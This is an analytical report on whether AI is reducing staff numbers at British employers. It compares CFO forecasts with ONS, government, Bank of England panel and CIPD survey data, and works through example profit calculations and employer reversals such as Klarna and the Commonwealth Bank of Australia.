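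O'Shea and Brumpton-Childs could both be partly right. AI has little to do with it when a customer submits a meter reading through an ordinary web form instead of phoning. But if a chatbot sorts out a customer's bill, the customer's behaviour has changed because AI could handle the query. To show how much each kind of case contributed, Centrica would have to publish figures on how its digital channels resolved customers' questions. In November Sky News reported that Centrica would dismiss hundreds of staff to save money, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Британская газовая компания Centrica уволит сотни сотрудников, сообщает Sky News* (2026). Those job cuts may be part of the 1,300 or in addition to them.

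NatWest's figures show how easy it is to read too much into a fall in headcount. The bank said at its third-quarter results that it had 1,400 fewer staff than at the start of the year, with 1,000 of that fall in the latest quarter. Norman treats this as part of an AI squeeze on banking jobs. But about a quarter of the reduction came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy business, and employees who move to a buyer leave the bank's headcount without losing their jobs. The 1,400 also excludes staff NatWest gained by taking over the wealth manager Evelyn Partners.

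HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, told staff in May that AI would destroy some jobs and create others, and urged them not to fight it (Daily Sabah, *HSBC CEO appeals to staff not to fight AI*, 2026).

### Employers that changed their minds

The clearest reversals of AI job cuts have come from abroad. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of customer calls. The staff union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union complained to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and within weeks the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, IT Pro reports.

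The bank told TechRadar (*Now that's an embarassing U-turn*) that its first assessment had not properly considered everything relevant to the business. It had acted as if the bot had already saved staff time, while staff were working overtime to keep up with the calls. Forty-five posts is a tiny number for Australia's biggest bank, but any employer could make the same mistake.

The Swedish payments company Klarna went much further before reversing course. In early 2024 its chief executive claimed that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Klarna stopped hiring, and its headcount fell by about 22%, mostly through attrition. By 2025 it was recruiting customer support staff again and moving engineers and marketing staff into support roles. The chief executive admitted AI had been cheaper but produced worse results, according to IBISWorld's *The Doorman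 Fallacy*.

Smaller reversals may be common. Quartz reports that the recruitment firm Robert Half found that nearly one in three American hiring managers had cut a post because of AI and later brought somebody back to the same or a similar job. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in that finding. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed headcount cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. The new titles would make such reversals hard to count. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, also said that most recent workforce reductions owed more to the wider economy than to automation alone. A company that made cuts mainly because of the economy might start hiring again because business had picked up, even if its AI worked well.

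## Why fewer staff may not mean higher profit

Even permanent job cuts may do little for profit at first. In Deloitte's autumn survey, 52% of the CFOs expected AI to lower headcount within 12 months, but only a third expected it to help margins in that time. A CFO can sensibly expect fewer staff without an early gain in margins, even though wages are among the biggest costs at most companies.

### One company's sums

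Suppose a company has revenue of £1 billion, a payroll of £300 million and an operating profit of £100 million, which is a margin of 10%. AI lets it cut staff by 3%, which saves £9 million a year if the people who leave earn the average wage. The company spends £5 million a year on AI and pays £4 million once in redundancy costs. In the first year, the saving exactly covers both costs, so profit doesn't change. From the second year, operating profit is £4 million a year higher than before the cuts, and the margin is 10.4%.

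This company's CFO could truthfully have told Deloitte that AI would reduce headcount in the next year but would not raise margins. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Change in profit, first year | Change in profit, later years | Later margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | +£4m | 10.4% |
| AI costs £10m a year instead of £5m | −£5m | −£1m | 9.9% |
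| Staff leave halfway through the first year, on average | −£4.5m | +£4m | 10.4% |
| Attrition removes the posts, so there are no redundancy costs | +£4m | +£4m | 10.4% |
| Customers get half the wage saving in lower prices | −£4.5m | −£0.5m | 10.0% |

Redundancy costs and the date staff leave affect only the first year, but the company pays the AI bill every year. If that bill exceeds £9 million a year, the company loses money overall, however long it waits.

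The £9 million saving is uncertain. If the people who leave are mostly juniors on two-thirds of the average wage, the company saves £6 million, and only £1 million remains after the AI bill. Even the full £4 million gain could easily be hidden in the published accounts, because a 3% pay rise for the remaining staff would cost £8.7 million.

Two CFOs at identical companies could also answer the margin question differently, depending on how they measure profit. Many listed companies highlight an "underlying" operating profit that leaves out restructuring costs. On that measure, the company in the example gains £4 million in the first year too.

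### Savings that arrive late

Headcount is measured on a particular day, while profit is measured over a whole year. If the company removes the posts at the end of the tenth month, it finishes the year with 3% fewer staff but has saved only two months of wages for those posts, or £1.5 million.

In a 2025 survey by Deloitte, most respondents said a typical use of AI had taken two to four years to produce a satisfactory return, whereas companies normally expect technology to pay for itself in seven to 12 months. Some 91% of respondents also planned to increase their AI investment over the following year. A company that keeps starting projects will always have some that cost money but don't yet save any.

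Companies have so far reported mixed results from AI. In a PwC survey of 4,454 business leaders published in January 2026, 30% said AI had increased revenue, 26% said it had lowered costs, and 56% had seen neither, according to Telecare Aware. Only about 12%, then, had seen both. AI had increased costs at 22% of the companies, nearly as many as had saved money. Given these results, the expectation among only a third of British CFOs that AI will help margins within a year is not especially pessimistic.

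Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), published on 29 October, found that 81% of the companies surveyed reported faster decision-making and execution, but its headline described the value as "uneven". A company that approves a loan in an hour instead of a day may please the customer without cutting its costs. According to Van der Ceelen's *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026), Deloitte's international research shows that AI makes businesses more efficient but has so far had a limited effect on how they operate.

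Some of the benefit of AI stays with the worker, since an hour saved doesn't lower anyone's salary. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes McKinsey's global survey, which found that organisations were still trying to capture more of the benefits workers get from using AI individually. ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that almost nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but that its effect on company finances lagged behind.

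In *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business*, Gibson (2026) reports that Gartner analyst Grace Gstalder likewise calls the time AI frees "a resource, not a return". Gartner wants CFOs to decide in advance how teams should use the spare hours, for example to do work the company now pays outside suppliers for, and then to hold teams responsible for using them that way.

Gartner also asked 1,303 senior managers, each in charge of a function such as finance or marketing, how AI had directly affected the size of their workforce. Between January and April 2026, 23% reported a reduction and 17% an increase. Gstalder said AI was pushing out staff with weak digital skills while raising demand for people with strong ones, who usually cost more. If a company replaces ten clerks on £30,000 with five engineers on £60,000, its headcount falls by five but its payroll stays the same.

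### AI bills that are hard to predict

Companies have traditionally bought office software at a fixed price per user, but many AI suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The bill therefore depends on how much staff use the software. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without waiting for a person, can use far more tokens than someone typing questions. If the price per token halves but use quadruples, the bill doubles. For the company in the example, that would turn a gain of £4 million a year into a loss of £1 million.

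This seems to be happening widely. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that bills were rising although token costs were falling. In the United States, a July survey by the consulting and accountancy firm EY found that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs (McWilliams, 2026, *EY Survey*). U.S. Bank's September survey found that finance leaders were confident about their companies' prospects, but many worried about going over budget on AI (Cohn, 2026, *CFOs spending heavily on AI*).

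In the second quarter of 2026, Deloitte surveyed 200 North American CFOs at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), the CFOs' main concerns about AI governance were uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks, but 96% were at least somewhat confident in their company's framework for governing AI.

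The next quarter's results give some reason to doubt that confidence. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most companies would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if spending went over the approved budget. A delay of a few days need not be very expensive. The company in the example spends about £14,000 a day on AI, so even five days at ten times the normal rate would cost less than £1 million. Steady growth in AI use is a bigger threat to its margin, because managers may not want to stop staff from using a tool that works.

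Some companies don't know how much they spend on AI. Gartner (2026) reported in September that about 11% of the 1,303 managers in the survey did not know what their function had spent on it in 2025. Average spending was 12% of the function's budget, and 85% of the managers planned to spend more in 2026.

Deloitte also surveyed finance executives in 26 countries in spring 2026, and 35% planned to keep managing AI costs as they already did because they thought those costs would "remain modest". ESG Dive, which reported the finding, adds that many business leaders have begun telling staff to use AI for fewer kinds of task. This should reduce AI costs, but it could also reduce the time saved, and therefore the number of jobs a company can cut.

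### Job cuts that pay for AI

A company may also spend the money saved from job cuts on more AI instead of keeping it as profit. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) describes an August 2026 Gartner survey of 150 finance executives at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. Of these executives, 54% planned to fund increases in AI spending in 2027 by cutting headcount and other costs in selling, general and administrative functions, which include sales, marketing, finance and human resources. If the company in the example spent its whole £9 million saving on AI, it would have 3% fewer staff and the same profit.

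The 54% is easy to misread as the share of companies dismissing people to buy software. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, gives a more detailed breakdown of where the money was coming from:

| Source of money for AI | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| New budget on top of existing spending | 46% |
| Savings on headcount or consultants | 25% |
| Budgets outside IT, such as marketing or operations | 23% |
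| Cuts to other software | 15% |
| Savings from AI already in use | 4% |

The shares add up to 113%, so some organisations must have used more than one source of funding. Only a quarter were using savings on headcount or consultants, and some of those may have cut only the consultants. Just 4% were using savings from earlier AI projects. If those projects had been producing large savings, finance executives would probably have used more of that money for the next ones.

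In the same survey, 70% of finance chiefs expected AI to reduce headcount in selling and administration, but only 41% planned to cut their overall workforce, and 43% planned to increase headcount in 2027. At least 29% therefore expected AI to reduce headcount in those functions but did not plan an overall cut. Their companies could spend the savings from one department on staff in another.

Gartner advises CFOs to stop treating AI as a cost-cutting project. It warns that a company that cuts staff before its new systems are ready can lose knowledge that only those staff had. It also warns that demanding payback within 12 months could leave projects that need longer without funding. Gartner sells research and advice to executives, so it benefits if they find AI difficult, but the example shows the risk. If the company turns out to need a third of the posts it cut and fills them with contractors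 at twice the cost, the £9 million saving falls to £3 million, which is less than it spends on AI.

### Staff who don't use the tools

A company pays for an AI licence whether or not anyone uses it. Euan Blair, founder of the training company Multiverse, told Bloomberg that almost no firms knew what their people could do with AI, and said "that is where their spend is going to waste" (The Straits Times).

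Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a January report based on a survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, found that companies had given about 60% of workers access to approved AI tools, up from under 40% a year earlier. Many of the workers with access were not making full use of it. Because access grew by about half in a year, probably not everyone has learned to use the tools well yet.

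Training should help margins in the long run, but it hurts them in the first year. A company that sends 5,000 people on a two-day course loses 10,000 working days, or about 45 years of one person's work, and also has to pay for the course. A CFO who budgets for this has another reason to expect no gain in margins within 12 months.

### Savings that go to customers

A company keeps what it saves through AI only if rivals with similar software don't force it to cut its prices. In the example, the company saves £9 million in wages, but price cuts worth £4 million, or 0.4% of its revenue, would wipe out its entire gain. Customers would benefit, and the company would still have fewer staff.

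Software companies already face an unusual form of this pressure, because their customers can use AI to build software themselves. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. A software company whose customers can do this may have to lower its prices even if AI has made its own programmers much faster.

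Competition probably explains less of the CFOs' caution than timing does. Many business contracts fix prices for a year or more, so customers may not see much of the saving within 12 months. Competition matters more in later years, when redundancy costs are over and firms should be making the full savings.

### The case for cutting early

Some executives would accept all of this and still cut jobs now, because they see the early cuts as an investment. A company has to pay for software, training and redundancies before it can reorganise its work, and they expect the large return to come afterwards. Suppose the company in the example eventually manages with 6% fewer people, while its AI bill doubles to £10 million. It would then save £18 million a year in wages and add £8 million to profit, twice the original gain.

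The delay has a well-known precedent. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The big improvement in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings and production lines around small motors on individual machines.

Recent surveys also provide some support. In the first quarter of 2026, the 200 CFOs in Deloitte's North American survey chose automation or technology upgrades as their most effective way to control costs, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Facing cost pressures, CFOs turn to AI and automation*. That answer covers much more than AI, but it comes from people who knew what their companies had spent. By November, some firms were finally seeing a return on AI, although they still didn't understand well what had worked (Hale, 2026, *'The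 progress is real'*). British CFOs also seem to expect a delay, since in July far more of them expected gains from AI within five years than within 12 months.

This is good evidence that returns take time, but it doesn't show that cutting jobs early helps produce them. A company could invest in AI, keep its staff while it reorganises, and cut jobs later, once it knows which ones it can spare. The argument for cutting sooner is that the savings help pay for the investment and that managers with fewer people have to find new ways of working, while the argument for waiting is that the people who understand the old process are often the ones who can redesign it.

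The most direct evidence on this choice comes from a Gartner survey of 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies had revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents or other automation. In May, Gartner (2026) wrote that about 80% of the executives reported workforce reductions, and that the rate was nearly the same at companies with high returns as at those with modest or negative ones. If early cuts were the main way to get a good return, the companies with high returns should have made them more often.

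However, the survey covered only one point in time, so companies that had cut jobs as an investment might not have seen the return yet. It also compared how many companies had cut staff, but not how many jobs each had cut or whether the new systems were ready.

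## How many British firms say AI has already cut their staff

The best British figures on staff cuts that employers say AI has already caused come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency. The ONS published a new edition of *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) on 8 October 2026, six days before Deloitte's release. Among AI-using businesses with ten or more employees, 6% said AI had reduced their headcount and under 1% said it had increased it. Both shares had been roughly stable for a year.

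The ONS's 6% is a share of the businesses that use AI, while Deloitte's 52% is a share of all the CFOs who answered. Since 38% of businesses with ten or more employees use AI, the ONS figure is about 2.3% as a share of all such businesses. Out of every 1,000, about 23 report that AI has reduced their headcount, and at most three or four report that it has increased it.

Because more businesses use AI each quarter, a stable 6% of users means that a growing number report cuts. If 300 of the 1,000 businesses used AI a year earlier, 6% of them would be 18, compared with 23 now. New users have had little time to cut staff, so they should lower the share. Since it held steady, some longer-standing users had probably begun to report cuts.

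### Who answers the ONS survey

The figures come from the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that the ONS sends to private-sector businesses every two weeks. The ONS asks the AI questions only once a quarter, so the next headcount results should come from the December round. It weights the answers to represent the businesses in the industries the survey covers, and publishes confidence intervals with the results. It labels the results "official statistics in development" and advises using them with caution.

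In July 2026 ONS published a longer analysis of the June round, which had a response rate of 26.7%. It gives the number of responding businesses as 38,637, but the survey normally contacts about that many, so the number of replies was probably nearer 10,300. That is still more than 150 times as many as Deloitte received.

In the analysis, cuts were most common at medium-sized businesses, where just under 7% of AI users reported one, and slightly less common at small ones. Large businesses, those with 250 or more employees, were more likely to use AI than those with fewer than ten (49% compared with 28%). If AI users at large businesses were no more likely to report a cut than those at medium-sized ones, at most about 3.4% of all large businesses reported one (7% of 49%). ITPro's *UK firms are automating roles* reports staff increases at only 1% of the smallest businesses and 1.2% of the largest.

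Among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a fall and 1% a rise. The other 30% or so gave no clear answer, presumably because they were unsure or thought the question did not apply to them. If they had split like the rest, about 9% of the whole group would have reported a fall. Even if that share applied to every AI user, it would be only about 3% of all businesses.

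### Why 2.3% can't be subtracted from 52%

The 2.3% of firms that report AI job cuts and the 52% that expect them can overlap. For example, a company that has already cut 100 posts because of AI and plans to cut another 100 belongs in both figures. Subtracting 2.3% from 52% would remove that company from the forecast just because it had already started cutting. The difference therefore does not show that half of British firms still have their AI cuts ahead of them, or that half of the CFOs were exaggerating.

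The surveys also cover different companies. Only about 3% of British businesses with ten or more employees have 250 or more, so the ONS figure mostly describes small employers such as builders, restaurants and shops. Deloitte's respondents mostly work for large companies.

The industries covered also differ. The ONS survey excludes finance and insurance, energy supply, oil and gas extraction, agriculture and the public sector, so it does not cover the main businesses of Barclays, NatWest, Standard Chartered and Centrica.

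The ONS asked what AI had done to headcount so far, while Deloitte asked what it would do over the next 12 months. The ONS survey itself allows a closer comparison of experience with expectation. In late December 2025, 4% of businesses of all sizes that used AI said it had reduced their headcount, and 5% of businesses planning to adopt AI within three months expected it to do so.

Those two figures are much closer together than 2.3% and 52%, and come from the same questionnaire in the same fortnight. But the businesses planning to adopt AI had little experience of it, and most were probably tiny, as most British businesses are. The 5% also leaves out the forecasts of existing users, who may have expected further cuts. Still, it shows that far from all British employers expect AI to reduce headcount, even among those about to start using it.

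### Most businesses use AI lightly

One likely reason so few businesses report cuts is that they don't use AI for much. In June 2026 the ONS asked for the first time how extensively businesses used it. Only 10% of AI users with ten or more employees said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The share was 17% among users with fewer than ten employees and 9% among those with 250 or more, perhaps because one or two keen people can make up much of a very small firm's workforce.

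The ONS also reports that at 15% of businesses with ten or more employees, more than half the staff used AI in their daily work. It doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all businesses or only of those using AI. It is probably a share of those using AI, which would mean that most staff used AI daily at only about 5% of all businesses. A figure of 15% of all businesses would be 43% of businesses using AI, which is hard to reconcile with only 10% using it extensively.

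Firms that used AI had adopted an average of 1.6 AI technologies in June 2026, up only slightly from 1.4 in September 2023. Language models were the most common, used by 18% of businesses with ten or more employees, followed by tools for creating images and other visual content, at 16%. The average is a poor guide to the effect on jobs, because a call centre that lets a language model answer most of its customers uses one technology, while an estate agent that occasionally uses a chatbot and an image generator uses two.

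A survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, a business organisation, found a similar lack of cuts among different respondents. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that 54% of the firms surveyed used AI and that about 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized. Among these smaller firms, 95% of AI users said that it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said that job roles were unchanged. At most about 5% of users, or roughly 2.7% of all firms, had therefore seen any effect on workforce size, up or down, which is close to the ONS's 2.3%.

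The same survey suggests that cuts are concentrated among firms with bespoke AI systems, meaning AI built or adapted for their business. About one in ten firms had such a system, while most AI users relied on general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, the University of Essex institute that helped to analyse the answers, reports that firms with bespoke systems were more likely to expect cuts. About a fifth of them had already reduced staffing because of AI. That is about 2% of all firms, so they could account for most of the cuts in the survey.

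Bespoke systems cost money, so a firm is more likely to buy one if it already has a lot of routine work to automate. Some firms may have bought theirs to reduce staff. A firm that gets the same software later, for another purpose, could have quite different results, so it would be wrong to conclude that 20% of businesses will cut staff once they all have bespoke systems.

### The government's 2026 survey

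The government has its own survey of AI use. The second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), came out on 29 October. Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Researchers then held longer interviews with 50 of them, according to the department's full report, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). They also prepared seven case studies, including ones on a hotel, a coach company and an outdoor play charity.

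The first round took place between February and May 2025. Technopolis, one of the two firms that carried it out, says the sample was 3,500 businesses. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that adoption doubled between the rounds.

| Position on AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses at least one AI technology | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to introduce it | 5% | 6% |
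| Has no current plans to | 29% | 24% |
| Considers it not relevant | 51% | 38% |

The share of firms that considered AI irrelevant fell by 13 points, much more than the share with no plans to use it. Many of the new users may therefore be firms that recently saw no purpose in AI, which would fit with light use. Adoption was highest in information and communication, at 61%, and real estate, at 45%. Finance and business services were both at 39%. Adoption among larger firms was 52%.

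Businesses that used AI or planned to use it mostly wanted it for office work. Administration was the most common area, at 81%, followed by marketing at 71% and IT at 66%. Language models can speed up much of this work, so the effect on jobs could be large. But only 14% of businesses considered their AI tools highly or critically important.

Half of the users said that AI had modestly raised productivity overall. Of all users, 24% reported lower operating costs, 9% reported higher costs and 64% reported no immediate effect. This means that about 7.7% of all businesses reported lower costs from AI and about 2.9% reported higher costs.

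Six times as many AI users reported these cost savings in the government survey as reported lower headcount in the ONS's December round, which also covered businesses of all sizes. The ratio is rough because the two surveys had different respondents, but most of the savings probably came from something other than a smaller workforce. A small business might have stopped paying a freelance copywriter, for instance, or needed less overtime.

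The department also asked businesses how they expected their workforces to change by 2030, about four years ahead, while Deloitte's survey asked about the next 12 months. A manager who expects AI to take two years to set up could forecast a smaller workforce by 2030 but no change within 12 months.

More firms are likely to find out whether AI cuts their staff, since 65% of businesses using or planning to use it expected to spend more on it. The biggest obstacle was limited skills or understanding of what AI could do for the business, which 67% of users said held them back. Among businesses not using AI, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return.

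### Why adoption estimates range from 30% to 70%

Estimates of how many British businesses use AI vary widely. The highest comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a four-country survey of senior executives.

| Survey | Businesses covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| ONS, June 2026 | Fewer than ten employees | 28% |
| Government, January to April 2026 | Representative sample | 32% |
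| ONS, June 2026 | Ten or more employees | 35% |
| ONS, June 2026 | 250 or more employees | 49% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, early 2026 | Mostly small and medium-sized | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | UK part of an executive survey | 71% |

Company size explains part of the range, since big companies are more likely to have at least one team using AI. But it can't explain the 71%, because even among the largest businesses in the ONS survey, only 49% reported using AI. The absence of banks and insurers from that survey can't explain it either, because the government found that only 39% of finance businesses used AI.

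The person who answers probably makes a bigger difference. A senior executive may have heard about a trial in the marketing department and count the company as a user. Someone filling in an official form may include only the software that the business has formally introduced. Staff also use AI without being told to. In another ONS survey, 55% of workers said that they used it for work or education, well above the 35% of businesses with ten or more employees. (The education part makes the workers' figure somewhat higher than it would be for work alone.)

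Surveys also differ in what they count. The ONS gives respondents a list of technologies and counts a business as a user if it has any of them, however little it uses them. A business whose accounting package has AI built in may not count that as using AI. Stricter questions give much lower figures. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of 1,320 micro and small businesses used AI regularly, while just 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. Yet Ingham notes that the insurance broker Simply Business put AI use among small businesses at 47%.

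AI adoption is also rising quickly, so even good surveys taken nine months apart should give different figures. The ONS put adoption at 23% of businesses of all sizes in late September 2025, up three percentage points from June. The British Chambers of Commerce recorded a rise from 35% to 54% between its 2025 and 2026 surveys.

A wider definition of AI use also lowers the share of users who report job cuts, because it adds light users who have had no reason to make any. Suppose 23 of 1,000 businesses have cut staff, all of them AI users. If a wider definition raises the number of users from 380 to 710, the share of users with cuts falls from 6% to 3.2%. The share of all businesses stays at 2.3%, so it is the safer figure for comparing surveys.

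### How far to trust a reported cut

A firm's answer to the ONS is in one way more believable than a company announcement, because the ONS doesn't reveal what individual businesses said. An employer can't use its answer to impress investors by crediting AI with a cut, and admitting to one won't start a row with a union. But the respondent can still be wrong, and a real cut could go unreported.

A wholesaler with 60 staff might install software that reads incoming orders, then not replace two order clerks who resign. Headcount falls by two, and a careful respondent will report that AI reduced it. But if the wholesaler hires two drivers in the same month, it still has 60 staff. The respondent could then reasonably answer "no change" to a question about overall headcount, and the survey wouldn't record the two clerical jobs that AI removed.

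It may be fairly common for firms to replace roles with AI without reporting a fall in headcount. In June around 10% of businesses told the ONS they were automating or replacing roles with AI, a larger share than reported a fall in headcount. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), the full version of the British standards body's nine-country study, says businesses appear to be using AI "to make cuts or freeze recruitment". An employer that has only just frozen recruitment may not have seen its headcount fall yet.

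The opposite mistake is to credit AI with a staff cut that would have happened anyway, for example because the business had lost customers. The ONS asks businesses about AI's effect but doesn't compare them with similar businesses that don't use it, so it can't separate AI from other causes.

Neither kind of mistake is likely to turn 2.3% into anything near half of all businesses. If respondents missed half of the real cases, the true figure would be 4.6%. If AI was responsible for only half of the reported cases, it would be a little over 1%. If both were true, the errors would cancel out. The British Chambers of Commerce got a similar result, and Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over three years, which makes a large error peculiar to the ONS survey less likely. But all these surveys rely on managers' judgement of what caused a change, so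 they could share a bias.

Payroll records would be a better test, because they show what happened to staff numbers regardless of what managers believe. The ONS has recently built a dataset that links employers to their employees, and it wants to use this to study how AI affects both. Researchers could then compare businesses that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, before and after adoption. They would still need to account for businesses that adopted AI because they were already planning to shrink, since their payrolls would have fallen anyway.

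## How large the expected cuts are and whether such forecasts come true

Deloitte's 52% is a share of companies and doesn't include the size of their cuts, so it can't show how many jobs the CFOs expected to go. If the companies all had the same number of staff, and 52% of them cut 2% of their staff while the rest made no change, their total employment would fall by about 1% (0.52 × 2%).

The table shows how that total changes with the size of the cut. It also includes 40% and 63%, the ends of the survey's confidence interval.

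| Average cut at companies making one | 40% of companies cut | 52% cut | 63% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The unknown size of the cuts makes the total far more uncertain than sampling error does. The total is a little over half as large again in the 63% column as in the 40% column, but ten times as large in the bottom row as in the top row.

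Companies differ in size, so an exact calculation multiplies each company's cut by its share of all staff and adds up the results. Assuming other companies make no change, total employment falls by 0.2% if the companies cutting 2% employ a tenth of all staff, and by 1.8% if they employ nine-tenths. Any company that hires more people because of AI makes the overall cut smaller.

### A survey that asks for the size

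The best British figures on the size of the expected cuts come from the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly online survey that the Bank of England has run since 2016. About 2,500 executives answer each month. Roughly 64% of them are CFOs or finance directors, who do the same job as Deloitte's respondents but at a much wider range of companies. Yotzov and colleagues used the panel for the British part of their survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026.

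The Bank doesn't pay the executives, and researchers recruit them by phone to confirm who they are and where they work. Both practices help keep out impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups.

The executives reported how AI had affected their number of employees over the past three years and how they expected it to do so over the next three. For each period, they chose one of five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. The researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%, then calculated an average that gives more weight to bigger employers.

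| AI's effect, according to UK executives | Past three years | Next three years, asked in early 2025 | Next three years, asked in winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | −0.14% | −0.8% | −1.4% |
| Sales per employee | +0.2% to +0.3% | +1.5% | +1.9% |

A fall of 1.4% over three years is a little under 0.5% a year. If all companies were the same size and 52% of them accounted for the whole fall, those companies would cut 0.9% of their staff a year on average. At a company of 10,000, that is 90 people a year. If 1,000 of its staff leave each year anyway, it could make the whole cut by leaving about one vacancy in 11 unfilled.

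The finance chiefs Deloitte surveyed may well have expected deeper cuts than that, since most of their companies are very large, and Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms expected AI to cut a larger share of their staff.

The 1.4% depends on the values that the researchers gave to each answer. Across the four countries, 18% of firms expected a small fall in employment and 8% a large one, which together would lower average employment by just over 1%. Expected increases at other firms reduce the average fall to 0.7%. If the firms expecting a large fall were planning to lose 15% of their staff, the average fall would be about 1.3%.

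In January 2026, some of the panel's British executives who expected cuts also said how these would come about. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing staff leaving. The question went to only half of that month's firms, so the split is approximate, but it fits the preference for attrition among Gartner's customer service managers.

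The British executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.9% and cut the number of employees by 1.4%, which implies that total sales would rise by only about 0.5%. About three-quarters of the expected productivity gain would therefore go to employing fewer people, and the rest to selling more.

AI alone does not easily explain some of the answers. Wholesale and retail firms expected the largest fall in employment, at 2%, followed by hotels and restaurants, at 1.8%. Yet hotels and restaurants expected much smaller productivity gains than information firms did. If a hotel cuts staff and its sales per employee barely rise, its total sales must fall, and AI is an unlikely reason for that. These industries employ many people on low wages, so the rise in the minimum wage and in national insurance may have influenced the answers.

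Firms whose workforce had grown quickly in 2025 also expected smaller AI cuts. This could be because they had other work for their staff to do. Or executives at shrinking firms may have been blaming AI for some cuts they would have made anyway.

### Employees expect more jobs

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees. On average, the employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the next three years, while American executives expected it to lower employment by 1.2%.

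| Expected effect of AI over three years, United States | Executives | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Sales per employee | +2.3% | +0.9% |

Employees use AI for 1.8 hours a week and executives for 1.7, so familiarity with the tools probably doesn't explain why their answers differ. Employees know more about how much of the job the software still gets wrong, but they also have a reason to hope it won't replace them. Executives see the budgets and decide whether to fill a vacancy, so their answer deserves more weight as a forecast of what employers will try to do.

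The researchers also asked around 2,000 British employees how much they used AI. They averaged about two hours a week, close to the American figure, but this doesn't show whether they share the Americans' optimism about jobs.

### What personnel managers expect

The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, asked a question much closer to Deloitte's and got a far lower figure. Its *Labour Market Outlook* (2026), the autumn edition of a quarterly survey, covered more than 2,000 employers. Of these, 21% expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next 12 months, and 61% expected it to make no difference. Among employers that knew their organisation used AI, 25% expected a reduction.

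Four in ten employers described their use of AI as ad hoc and experimental. Among those that had deeply integrated AI, 44% expected it to reduce headcount, but 17% expected it to create jobs, which was also the highest share of any group.

Deep integration was most common at large private employers, but only 15% of them had reached it. If 44% of that 15% expected cuts, they would make up less than 7% of all large private employers. The others forecasting cuts must have been relying on lighter use of AI, or on changes they had yet to make.

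In a CIPD survey the previous autumn, 17% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and 26% of those expected to lose more than a tenth of their staff. YouGov questioned 2,019 senior personnel managers and other decision-makers online between 19 September and 14 October 2025, and weighted the answers to represent British employers by size, sector and industry.

That means about 4% of employers expected a very large cut in a single year. If those employers lose 15% of their staff on average and the others forecasting cuts lose 3%, the average cut is about 6%. With 17% of employers making cuts, and all employers the same size, total employment falls by 1% that year. The Decision Maker Panel's executives expected a fall of only 1.4% over three years. Either the personnel managers expected bigger cuts than the executives did, or the panel's method, which counts a cut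 of 20% as 7.5%, understates some of the largest cuts.

Among the personnel managers who expected cuts in 2025, 62% thought clerical, junior managerial, professional or administrative jobs were the most likely to be cut. These categories cover much of any head office but leave out most drivers, cleaners, carers and shop staff.

The share of employers expecting cuts has risen since then, but it isn't certain by how much. CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook* (2025) gives the 17% next to a finding that 76% of employers allowed the use of AI, so the 17% could be a share of all employers or only of those that allowed AI. If it covers all employers, the share rose four points, to 21% in 2026. If it covers only those allowing AI, the closest comparison is with 25%, a rise of eight points. Even a four-point rise is more than chance would usually produce in two random samples of 2,000.

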